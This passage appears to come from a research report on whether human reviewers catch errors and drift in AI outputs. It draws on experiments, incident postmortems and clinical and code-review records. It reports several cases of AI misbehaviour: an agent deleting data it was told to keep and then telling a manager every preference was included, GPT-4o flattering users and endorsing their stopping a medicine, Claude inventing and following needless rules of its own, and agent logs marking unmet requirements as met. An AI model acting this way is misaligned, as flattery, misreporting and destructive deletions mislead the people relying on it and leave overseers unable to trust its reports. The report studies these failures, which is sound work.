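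The team also made the first three suggested values correct for one group and wrong for the other. This did not change how people handled the next seven. The result is a little surprising given the older experiments on automation complacency, but three good suggestions are a much shorter track record than an hour of reliable software.

That part of the study is also the closest any of these experiments came to testing drift. For one group, the supposed AI went from making no mistakes to being wrong more than half the time. Nobody asked the participants whether they had noticed the change. Their unchanged catch rate suggests that the error-free start did not make them less careful, but people can catch individual errors without realising that errors have become more frequent.

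The third change required people to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They then made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values, as the abstract of the published version of *Bias in the Loop* emphasises, but they also rejected fewer correct values. Accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in the team's statistical model. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject suggestions, rather than worse at telling correct values from wrong ones.

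That reluctance would still be a problem at the insurer, where approving a memo takes one click and rejecting it means writing a new one. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people flag errors and another correct them. They did not test this, but splitting the work would at least make flagging a memo as easy as approving it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to help people spot errors by changing how an agent's work was displayed. In their second study, participants used one of three summaries of the work to judge whether the agent's finished answer was right. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked each claim to a screenshot, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They took longer with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may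 explain some of the difference.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart emphasized process the most and did worst. A memo that moves sensibly from the facts to the policy to the exclusions might reassure a handler in the same way, even if one of those steps is wrong.

For the third study, the team combined the checklist with the agent's full log and linked each item to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong. The paper gives overall accuracy and average confidence ratings, from which it is possible to work out the number of answers in each category:

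| | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which is not a meaningful gain according to the paper. Based on the counts, the rise came entirely from fewer false alarms, as the catch rate was 54% with both displays. People recognised errors faster with the new display, but with so few participants that could be chance. They were also more confident about the errors they missed.

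One likely reason for the misplaced confidence is that the checklist relied on the agent's own log of its work. If the agent wrongly logged a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick beside it. An insurer could have the same problem if it asked its model to list the policy conditions the model had checked.

Giving people more time to investigate can also backfire. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and an invented language called Lojban. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right, then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate.

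GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants spent about 16 hours each on research and answered about 74% correctly, which is no better than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave. Their research had some value, because they moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But even when the answer was wrong, they were more confident in it after the research than before.

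Their explanations suggest that this was because many of them took finding nothing against the model's answer as a sign that it was right. That is a poor test in an unfamiliar field, where a layperson may not recognise evidence against an answer even when they see it. Half of the participants also got a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but the lists did not help. Experts later judged that only 39% of the questions on the lists for wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction.

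In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people answered questions with help from an older model that was right 75% of the time by itself. Those who could only chat with it scored 69%, and those who also read its arguments for both possible answers scored 73%. The arguments may have stopped people from abandoning correct answers, but these people still scored lower than the model alone.

People who answer what they know and defer to the model on the rest can look like effective reviewers. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model beat both the model and people working alone. On the factual questions, participants were more often right when they had exchanged fewer messages with the model. This is consistent with deferring to the model quickly instead of questioning it, though people may also have had longer conversations about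 harder questions. At the insurer, a handler who deferred in this way would catch errors in the areas she knew and approve everything else.

### When the reviewer's standard moves

All these experiments use an answer key and so depend on reviewers' standards staying the same, but those standards often change. In the first agent study, several participants changed what they wanted after they saw what the agent had produced. The aquarium's prices also varied by day. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices, so each would have marked a different total as correct.

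Shankar and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" for people revising their criteria as they grade AI outputs. The drift is in the reviewer rather than the system. It isn't necessarily a fault, because people often can't say exactly what they want until they have seen examples. A handler may not have decided how much corrosion counts as gradual wear until she has reviewed the model's output on twenty corroded pipes.

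The researchers did something similar in the second agent study. Participants could answer that they had insufficient information to judge, and the team at first planned to score every response as right or wrong. While the study was running, they realised that "insufficient" was a reasonable answer for several of the nine tasks, and they revised the scoring before they analysed the results.

A log of corrections can also mislead because a reviewer's standard can change over time. A handler who flags more memos in June than in January might sincerely report that the model has changed when only her standard has. One test would be to mix memos she approved in January into her June work and see whether she still approves them. Since the memos are identical, any difference in her decisions must come from her.

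### From missed errors to missed instability

Goulas and colleagues argue that experts who miss visible grading errors are even less likely to detect subtler flaws. Whether people who miss planted errors would also miss instability depends on what they can see.

The catch rate is relevant when an unstable system produces an output with an error that a reviewer could spot without seeing a second output. In the earlier example, 180 of 1,000 pairs of identical files get conflicting memos. If one memo in each of those pairs misquotes the policy, and the reviewer catches 60% of such mistakes, she will stop the bad memo in 108 of the 180 cases. If catching the mistake requires an understanding of the rules, and she does no better than the online workers, at 31%, she will stop it in about 56. She doesn't learn in either case that the system gives two answers for identical files.

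When both memos are plausible, as with the burst pipe, she can flag them only by false alarm, as the earlier discussion of signal detection showed. If her false alarm rate is 5%, at least one of the two memos will get a flag in

1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%

of the conflicting pairs, or about 18 of the 180, and in the same share of the pairs that agree. A better catch rate for errors would not change this.

The agent studies contain a real example of contradictory assumptions across tasks. When pricing tickets for a children's museum in Seattle, the agent consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington State. When pricing tickets for the aquarium, it consistently assumed that the user lived elsewhere, apparently because the aquarium's website required visitors to tick a box to claim residency. Either assumption is reasonable for an unknown user, but they can't both be true of the same person. Only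 two of the 12 participants noticed the aquarium assumption, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. To notice the contradiction, someone would have had to review both tasks and remember the assumption made in each. Running either task again would not have exposed it, because the agent made the same assumption each time.

Conversely, people who catch few planted errors may still notice when two outputs conflict. The handler who approves a memo that misreads an exclusion clause may lack the legal knowledge to see the mistake, but she needs none to see that one memo recommends payment and another recommends refusal. Blind participants in the study of image descriptions could likewise use disagreement between descriptions as a cue without seeing the pictures.

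The earlier arithmetic showed that a log of corrections can hide drift if the catch rate changes too, and the emissions study suggests that a new type of error could be enough to change it. Suppose 4% of an insurer's memos contain a slip in a number, and its reviewers catch 82% of these. A model update then eliminates the slips but makes the model misapply a rule in 4% of memos, of which reviewers catch 31%. The share of memos with a recorded error falls by more than half, from 3.3% to 1.2%, even though the system is wrong just as often and its mistakes are harder to see.

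## Incidents in which deployed AI models got worse: who noticed, and when

The model update in that example is invented, but AI companies have released real changes that made their systems worse, and some have published accounts of how they discovered the problem. These incidents are direct evidence about drift because users complained that a system had changed, not just that it had made single errors. But they don't give a catch rate, because nobody counted the users who didn't notice the change.

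### Three server faults in Claude

Between August and early September 2025, three faults on Anthropic's servers lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). One began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made this much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

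Users started complaining in early August. Anthropic could not tell these complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations did not show the decline. Anthropic says this is partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer could easily miss the problem. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

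The low rate helps explain why the early complaints were so unclear. If the fault had struck each request independently, the chance that a user who made 50 requests would meet it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.008)^50 ≈ 33%

Most of these users would have encountered the fault only once. One poor answer in fifty looks like ordinary variation between runs, and anyone who asked again would almost certainly have reached a working server.

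Misrouted requests were not independent of one another, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", which means that follow-up requests tend to go to the same server as the first. If the 50 requests come in five conversations of ten, and each conversation stays on one server, the chance of meeting the fault drops to 1 − 0.992^5, or about 4%, but an unlucky user sends ten requests in a row to the wrong server. The average remains 0.4 misrouted requests per user. Sticky routing makes a fault easier to notice for the few people who meet it, but their colleagues see nothing wrong and can't confirm it. Anthropic received contradictory reports and did not at first connect the surge of complaints on 29 August with the change it had made that day.

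About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The similarity to the 33% above is a coincidence, because the fault became much more common in the final week and Anthropic does not say how many requests each person made.

A more conspicuous fault began on 25 August. A wrong setting occasionally made Claude choose tokens that did not belong, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an Anthropic notice saying that what seems to be the same problem lasted 56.5 hours in Opus 4.1. The problem lasted about a week in Sonnet 4. Any reader can see that a Thai word is out of place in an English memo. Anthropic has since added an automatic check for such characters.

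The remaining fault could make the software drop the most likely next token. It came and went depending on unrelated details, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, which a user would have experienced as run-to-run variation. Anthropic confirmed the fault in one model, Haiku 3.5, and on 4 September withdrew the change that had exposed it. On 12 September it also withdrew the change for Opus 3, after noticing user reports that fitted the fault. It could not reproduce the problem in Sonnet 4, so nobody knows whether users of that model were affected.

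### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reasons less by default before it answers | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
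| Claude's earlier reasoning disappears during some sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction limits the length of its messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic had made the first change on purpose, to reduce long waits. Its tests showed slightly worse results, and it told users about the new setting in a message inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Some had presumably read the message, so their reports are weak evidence that people notice a change unaided. Most users kept the lower setting even after Anthropic made it more visible. They may have preferred the speed or not seen a difference.

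The second problem was a bug, so nobody had announced it. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's reasoning during a session. Anthropic meant to clear the older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but the software cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive.

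Users noticed the bug's effect on how the system behaved, although the faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, tests of its parts and of the whole product, automated verification, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

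The length limit had also gone through several weeks of testing without any sign of harm. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the hidden instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. No single user could have established that from her own work. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 70% to 67%, for example, would take about 3,800 tasks before the change and as many after it, according to the formula used earlier.

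Anthropic credits its users with making it possible to find the problems, particularly those who sent feedback from within the product or posted reproducible examples. In one forum exchange, an Anthropic engineer posting as bcherny read five sessions that a user had flagged. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented details, such as a version number, while the turns with extensive reasoning were correct. The user had chosen the high setting, so the lower default wasn't the cause. The user had noticed the wrong answers, but finding what they had in common required access to internal records.

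Many people were unsure whether the system had changed. One user quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* could not tell whether Anthropic had weakened the model or whether mixing tasks in one long conversation had made its output worse. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that users assumed they were at fault during the seven weeks before Anthropic gave an explanation. Others were sure enough to complain and, according to Fortune (2026), felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

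A user can also suspect a decline and work around it. In qwesr123's online discussion *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, one person thought they could feel a very small drop in quality and had made up for it with more detailed prompts. A handler who did the same would probably not report the drop, and her finished memos might look as good as before.

### One developer's logs

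The most detailed outside evidence about Claude Code comes from an analysis of 6,852 session files. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* both credit it to Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, who posted it on GitHub. The same counts appear on a page by a developer called benvanik, who says the logs are his and that Claude wrote the report. Laurenzo therefore seems to have publicised an analysis of someone else's sessions.

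In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), benvanik includes these figures:

| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files Claude read per file it edited | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files it had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Times the user interrupted it, per 1,000 actions | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

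These are counts of what Claude and its user did, so nobody had to judge the quality of the code to collect them. The number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change that Anthropic later identified, so the changes it identified can't explain most of the fall. Something else may have changed in February, or the tasks may have needed less reading. The developer also went from running at most three sessions at once in February to sometimes running ten or more in March, which makes the March figures harder to interpret.

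The page dates an independent report of the decline to 8 March, about three weeks after the steepest drop. This gap roughly indicates how long a change in how a system behaves can go without a complaint, even from people who use it all day.

The press reported a more dramatic figure, from a script the developer had written to catch phrases in which Claude gave up early or avoided responsibility. The script went off 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But he wrote it in response to such phrases, adding each one after a specific incident, so it may have never gone off earlier only because it wasn't running yet. The interruptions are better evidence, although they would also increase if he had become less patient.

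### GPT-4o: the testers who felt something was off

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model too eager to please. The model flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI released the update even though some people had noticed a change beforehand.

Before the update was released, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It decided that the testers' subjective impressions were not enough reason to hold back a model that users liked.

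The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the hidden instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), users had been sharing screenshots of the flattery, and one reported that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, which gave many people a chance to see the change.

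The user trial was a poor way to detect this kind of drift, because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which it believes probably made the problem worse. An office that judges its system by how often reviewers accept the output could make the same mistake. If the insurer's model drifted towards confirming each handler's first impression of a claim, handlers would approve more memos, and the manager would think the system had improved.

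OpenAI later concluded that it should have paid more attention to the testers. That may be right, but OpenAI did not report in the post how often testers have a similar feeling about an update that turns out to be fine. Without that false alarm rate, we can't tell from one correct warning how reliable such impressions are.

### Complaints without a confirmed cause

Users have also complained that models got worse when nobody could find a change to explain it. Users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse in the second half of 2023, and the company denied significantly changing its models after release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. In a later forum thread, *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, users guessed that OpenAI had shortened the model's reasoning to save computing power, but they offered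 no evidence beyond their own impressions.

Willison's comments show how hard it is to tell whether a complaint is justified. In August 2025, he noted that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. In April 2026, he wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the many complaints about Claude Code were based on real problems.

Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. They increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. In one post, *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a user said that Codex had helped write 300,000 lines of solid code in August but could not isolate a single persistent bug a month later. Reports like this give engineers little to work with. OpenAI saw no immediate sign of trouble in its own use or its main product statistics, but a team spent a week investigating full-time,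 and staff sorted through more than 100 reports a day.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found smaller causes but no single large one. These included slightly weaker results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People were also using Codex with more complicated set-ups, and performance fell when the model had to summarise its earlier work repeatedly in long sessions. Some users could therefore have had worse results from the same model because they were asking more of it.

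The investigation also missed a fault that slowed the programs Codex ran for some users. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside developer named Fitch, describes a security measure, merged into Codex on 30 September, that stopped these programs from finding the libraries they needed. The programs still ran, but in his test they took 11 times as long. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 100 days after the merge, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. This is Fitch's own account. The fault didn't affect what the model wrote, and it came too late to explain the earliest complaints. Still, an office that investigates a suspected decline and finds nothing can't assume that its reviewers imagined it.

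### The 2023 dispute about ChatGPT

Measurements, like impressions, can mislead. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on several tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. A workshop version of the paper, *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, attributes part of the fall to the June model being less likely to reason step by step when asked.

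An early version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers, all of them prime. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* repeated the test with 500 composite numbers. It found that the March model called almost every number prime and the June model called almost every number composite. In most cases, neither model checked for divisors. On this evidence, GPT-4 had never been able to recognise primes reliably, and only its default guess had changed.

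The later figure of 84% suggests that the March model did somewhat better than guessing on a mix of prime and composite numbers. The two results may be compatible, because the critics left out composite numbers with small factors, which are the easiest to recognise. They had a similar objection to the paper's coding test, which counted a program as a failure if the model added any text around it, even if the code was correct.

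They argue more generally that a model's behaviour can change a great deal while its capability stays the same, because companies regularly adjust how a model responds but rarely repeat the expensive training that gives it most of its abilities. They add that this doesn't help users much, because their carefully developed prompts may still stop working.

At the insurer, a change in the model's behaviour could do serious harm without affecting its accuracy. Suppose the model treats doubtful corrosion claims as sudden damage in January and as gradual wear in June. If half of these claims really are sudden damage, it is right equally often in both months, but its errors change from wrongly paying customers to wrongly refusing them. Its accuracy would collapse on a test made up entirely of valid claims but stay the same on a balanced one. A handler who noticed the run of refusals would be right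 that the system had drifted, even if her manager could show that its accuracy was steady.

### Later incidents in 2026

Users detect some faults quickly because the damage is obvious without comparing outputs. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated what its employee Thibault Sottiaux called "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files (quoted in Willison, 2026). The same month, after a day of reading feedback, OpenAI acknowledged that some existing multi-agent workflows had got worse with a product launch (The Decoder, *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*).

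Companies can detect failed requests faster still. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records an incident on 27 November in which the company announced a fix six minutes after its first notice. Despite its title, the incident involved an unusual number of request errors, not worse answers. If a handler complains about poor memos, a manager who checks a status page like this one may see no problem reported, because the page might not cover answer quality.

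Sometimes the provider knows about a decline from the start. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae, OpenAI's report that day showed that the updated model made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six measures, though fewer than the model used in August. Its score on a set of hard health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100, and its answers to health questions became about 12% shorter on average. A user could easily notice the shorter answers without suspecting that they were also less accurate.

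A provider may also hide a change deliberately. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it restricted some answers about language model research without telling users, to keep competitors from using Claude to develop rival systems. *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the hidden restriction on 10 June, two days after introducing it, and admitted that the secrecy had been a mistake. People who know that a company has hidden one change may be quicker to suspect it of hiding another. In November, many users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Anthropic denied it and blamed some of the behaviour on excessive caution, saying that Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful.

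People at the matchmaking company Keeper apparently missed contradictions while Claude was working on its code. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes the accusation by Jake Kozloski, who runs the company. By his account, staff had told Claude to keep all the preferences that members listed about a partner's looks. On 22 October, Claude told an engineer that preferences about skin tone would stay, but hours later an agent working on the same code deleted them. On 19 November, Claude drafted a message telling a manager that every preference was included. Eleven minutes later, it noted that one in seven of the members it had sampled had no usable preferences left. Kozloski announced the problem on 27 November, five weeks after the deletion, having asked one of Google's models to examine the code.

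The evidence is one-sided. Kozloski had asked the Google model specifically whether Claude had sabotaged the code, and the same model summarised the logs that he published. Questioning Claude would not settle the matter either. The software founder Drew Breunig, cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, points out that a model almost always apologises after a failed session, even when its decision was right. But if the timeline is accurate, reading any one of the reassuring messages would have given Keeper's staff no reason to doubt it. Someone had to compare the messages with the code or with Claude's own notes to find the problem.

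### What many users can detect together

Complaints from thousands of users can reveal a fault that no single user would notice. If a service handles a million requests a day, 2% of its answers are normally poor, and users report one poor answer in a thousand, the provider would get about 20 reports a day. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests and spoils half of those would raise the number to about 24, which is well within the usual daily variation. Over 24 days, the time between the start of Anthropic's routing fault and the change that made it worse, the provider would get about 576 reports instead of 480. That difference is more than four times the standard deviation of about 22, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. If the fault then spread to 16% of requests, reports would rise to about 100 a day.

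This assumes that people complain at a steady rate, but a new model or a widely shared post can change the number of complaints without any change in quality. A provider would have to separate these effects from a real change in quality. For an insurer that produces 200 memos a day, a fault at 0.8% would affect only one or two of them, so its handlers would depend on the provider to notice and on users elsewhere to complain.

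Programmers made many of these complaints, and they have advantages that most reviewers lack. Faulty code often fails when someone runs it, and logs record what an agent did. A user quoted by InfoQ said that drops in quality are obvious to someone working interactively with Claude Code but go unnoticed in an automated process until several steps later. A claims handler reads each memo, but she may not learn that a claim was wrongly refused until the customer appeals.

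The companies wrote most of these accounts themselves. They chose which incidents to explain and which figures to publish. Outsiders can't check what share of requests was affected or when staff first suspected a problem. A company has some reason to describe a fault as accidental and already fixed, although Anthropic and OpenAI both admitted errors that made them look careless.

A more basic limitation is that these cases include only drift that somebody eventually noticed, so the delays of three days to about three months don't account for drift that was never discovered. If a provider's tests missed a change and its users adapted to it, nobody would have written a report, and the cases can't show how often that happens.

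## Records of routine review in clinics, software teams and offices

Many hospitals and software teams log edits and approvals whether or not anything has gone wrong, so their records aren't limited to problems that somebody noticed. But the logs rarely show which outputs were faulty, so an approval could mean either that the reviewer found nothing wrong or that they didn't look. The logs also mostly provide evidence about errors, not instability.

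### Clinical notes

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes that doctors at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software, not a language model, turned each dictation into text. A professional transcriptionist then edited the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it.

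The percentages are the shares of notes with at least one clinically significant error, and most of the fall came before the doctor's review:

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 63.6% | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 | 461 |
| After the doctor signed | 7.8% | 21 | 328 |

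The doctor's step most closely resembles human review of AI drafts. It removed about half of the remaining significant errors and 29% of all errors. These are net figures, since doctors can also introduce errors as they edit.

Zhou and colleagues could work this out because they made their own transcript of each recording and compared every version with it. Their count was still imperfect, since when two annotators marked the same 33 notes, each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found.

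Some doctors may have signed their notes without reading them. Sixteen signed notes still contained the marks transcriptionists leave where they can't make out a word, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Half the notes went unsigned for almost a day or longer, and one went unsigned for 146 days, by which time the doctor may not have remembered the dictation.

O'Kane and colleagues point out that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. One doctor in the 2016 sample dictated an order for the painkiller oxycodone every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", but the sentence still read normally, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put the phrase back. By contrast, "driving an Academy" in place of "driving a Camry" is an obvious error.

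The counts partly support this explanation. In their review, the doctors corrected about 42% of the remaining wrong words but only 24% of the missing ones. However, they corrected an even smaller share of the extra words, 18%, and most of these errors were trivial.

Omissions are also common in notes drafted by language models. O'Kane and colleagues report that the drafts left out relevant content from 3.45% of transcript sentences, and that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contained invented content. They also report that different AI products agreed on only 35.8% of statements about the same consultation. That figure measures variation between products rather than between runs, but a doctor who uses one product wouldn't see either.

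*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at a Californian medical centre. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests or procedures, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses; some passages fell into more than one category. Changes of terminology or style were much less common. One clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with 500 mg, and others softened "due to" to "likely due to".

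These clinicians were clearly doing more than tidying the prose. About 31% of the word-level changes were insertions, so they did fill some gaps. But the study can't show how many mistakes or gaps they missed, because it included only edited notes and nobody checked whether the drafts or the final versions were correct. An edit could therefore be a correction, a preference or a detail from the patient's chart, which most of these tools can't read.

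### Replies to patients

Hospitals also use language models to draft replies to patients' messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises several live pilots. Clinicians used 12% of the drafts in one pilot and an average of 20% in another. In a third, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, but nurses had joined the physicians by then, so the rise may not reflect greater trust in the drafts. Clinicians in that pilot used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. A later review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), also reports low use and a near-universal need for edits.

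Clinicians may leave a draft unused even when nothing is wrong with it, so these figures are not necessarily evidence of vigilance. Suppose that one draft in ten is faulty and clinicians use one in five regardless of quality, perhaps because they prefer to write their own replies. They would discard 80% of the faulty drafts, which could look like a high catch rate, but they would also discard 80% of the sound ones. One in ten of the drafts they used would still be faulty before any edits.

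Edits are also inconclusive evidence that reviewers notice errors. In one pilot, physicians kept the pleasantries from the AI drafts and made substantive changes to the rest, but the record can't show whether those changes removed every error. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues mentioned earlier, primary care doctors sent faulty drafts.

Different records can also lead to different conclusions about whether a system has improved. In the pilot with the 2.6% figure, clinicians gave fewer thumbs-down ratings after the team rewrote the model's instructions, but they used no more of the drafts.

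### The Mayo Clinic's algorithms

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 algorithms that it built for medical images. These aren't language models. Most outline organs or process scans, and together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to report that results were missing. The account includes four problems:

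| Problem | How the clinic found it | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm that maps nerve fibres stopped running | Weekly counts of runs | A changed label on the scans |
| The algorithm that outlines the prostate stopped running | Weekly counts of runs | Changes to the clinic's technical systems |
| Staff recorded unusually many decisions on body composition results | Weekly check of user actions | A new user responding to results they didn't need |
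| The algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck often failed | Staff reports, then an annual review | Large images and thin slices, often from new scanners |

Cook and colleagues don't report how long each problem went undetected. A weekly count should reveal a complete stop within a week or two. The artery failures took much longer to explain. The failure rate rose through much of 2024 before the annual review found the pattern.

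Staff had noticed the individual failures because, when the algorithm produced nothing, specialists had to outline the arteries by hand, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. They reported case after case, but each one looked unique. The team found the link to image size only when it analysed the cases together. An insurer could miss a pattern in the same way if several handlers each corrected an odd memo and nobody compared the corrections.

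The problems in the table involved missing results or a user's mistake. A count of runs would not reveal an algorithm that ran normally but outlined the wrong area. The clinic relies largely on staff to report that kind of fault, though for three algorithms it can also compare the AI's outlines with staff's corrected versions. Its record of which results radiologists accept is incomplete, because they can look at a result and use it without pressing a button.

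### Incident reports and rates of agreement

According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, hospitals often depend on informal feedback, retrospective audits and reports of adverse events to monitor their AI, and these methods can miss gradual drift.

In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) doubt that incident reports would be enough if AI reported normal X-rays without a radiologist, because people rarely report problems with medical devices. They suggest that radiologists reread a random sample of the X-rays that the AI calls normal.

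Incident reports would be an even poorer guide to contradictions between outputs, because someone has to notice harm, connect it to the AI and take the time to report it. If the insurer refuses one burst pipe claim and pays an identical one, the customer who was refused may complain, but the one who was paid has no reason to, and neither knows about the memo on the other's claim.

Some organisations track how often reviewers agree with the AI. In the FAMOS study, eight readers at two British hospital trusts each accepted or rejected AI findings on 180 old chest X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement did not rise at one trust, but at the other it rose from about 70% to just over 80%, according to the study's statistical model. The AI software received no updates during the study, so the rise probably came from a change in the readers.

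The readers whose agreement rose may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have begun checking less carefully. The team couldn't tell which, because nobody had established whether the AI's findings were correct. These readers were junior doctors who fitted the task around their clinical duties, while most readers at the other trust were experienced and had time set aside. This fits the older finding that competing tasks encourage complacency. But each trust had only four readers, and no single reader's agreement changed by more than chance could explain.

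The monitoring platform also deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the team had extracted the data from the trust where agreement rose, so the team couldn't check whether the pattern of AI findings had shifted there too. An office that wants to investigate drift months later needs to keep its outputs for at least that long.

### Code review

Software teams keep unusually detailed records of review. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before the team merges it into the shared code. If the change causes problems later, the team can revert it.

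*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company through a "2x mandate", during which its developers used AI to produce much more code. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before. At the April 2026 level of AI use, there were 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer as before, and 1.4 times as many reverts.

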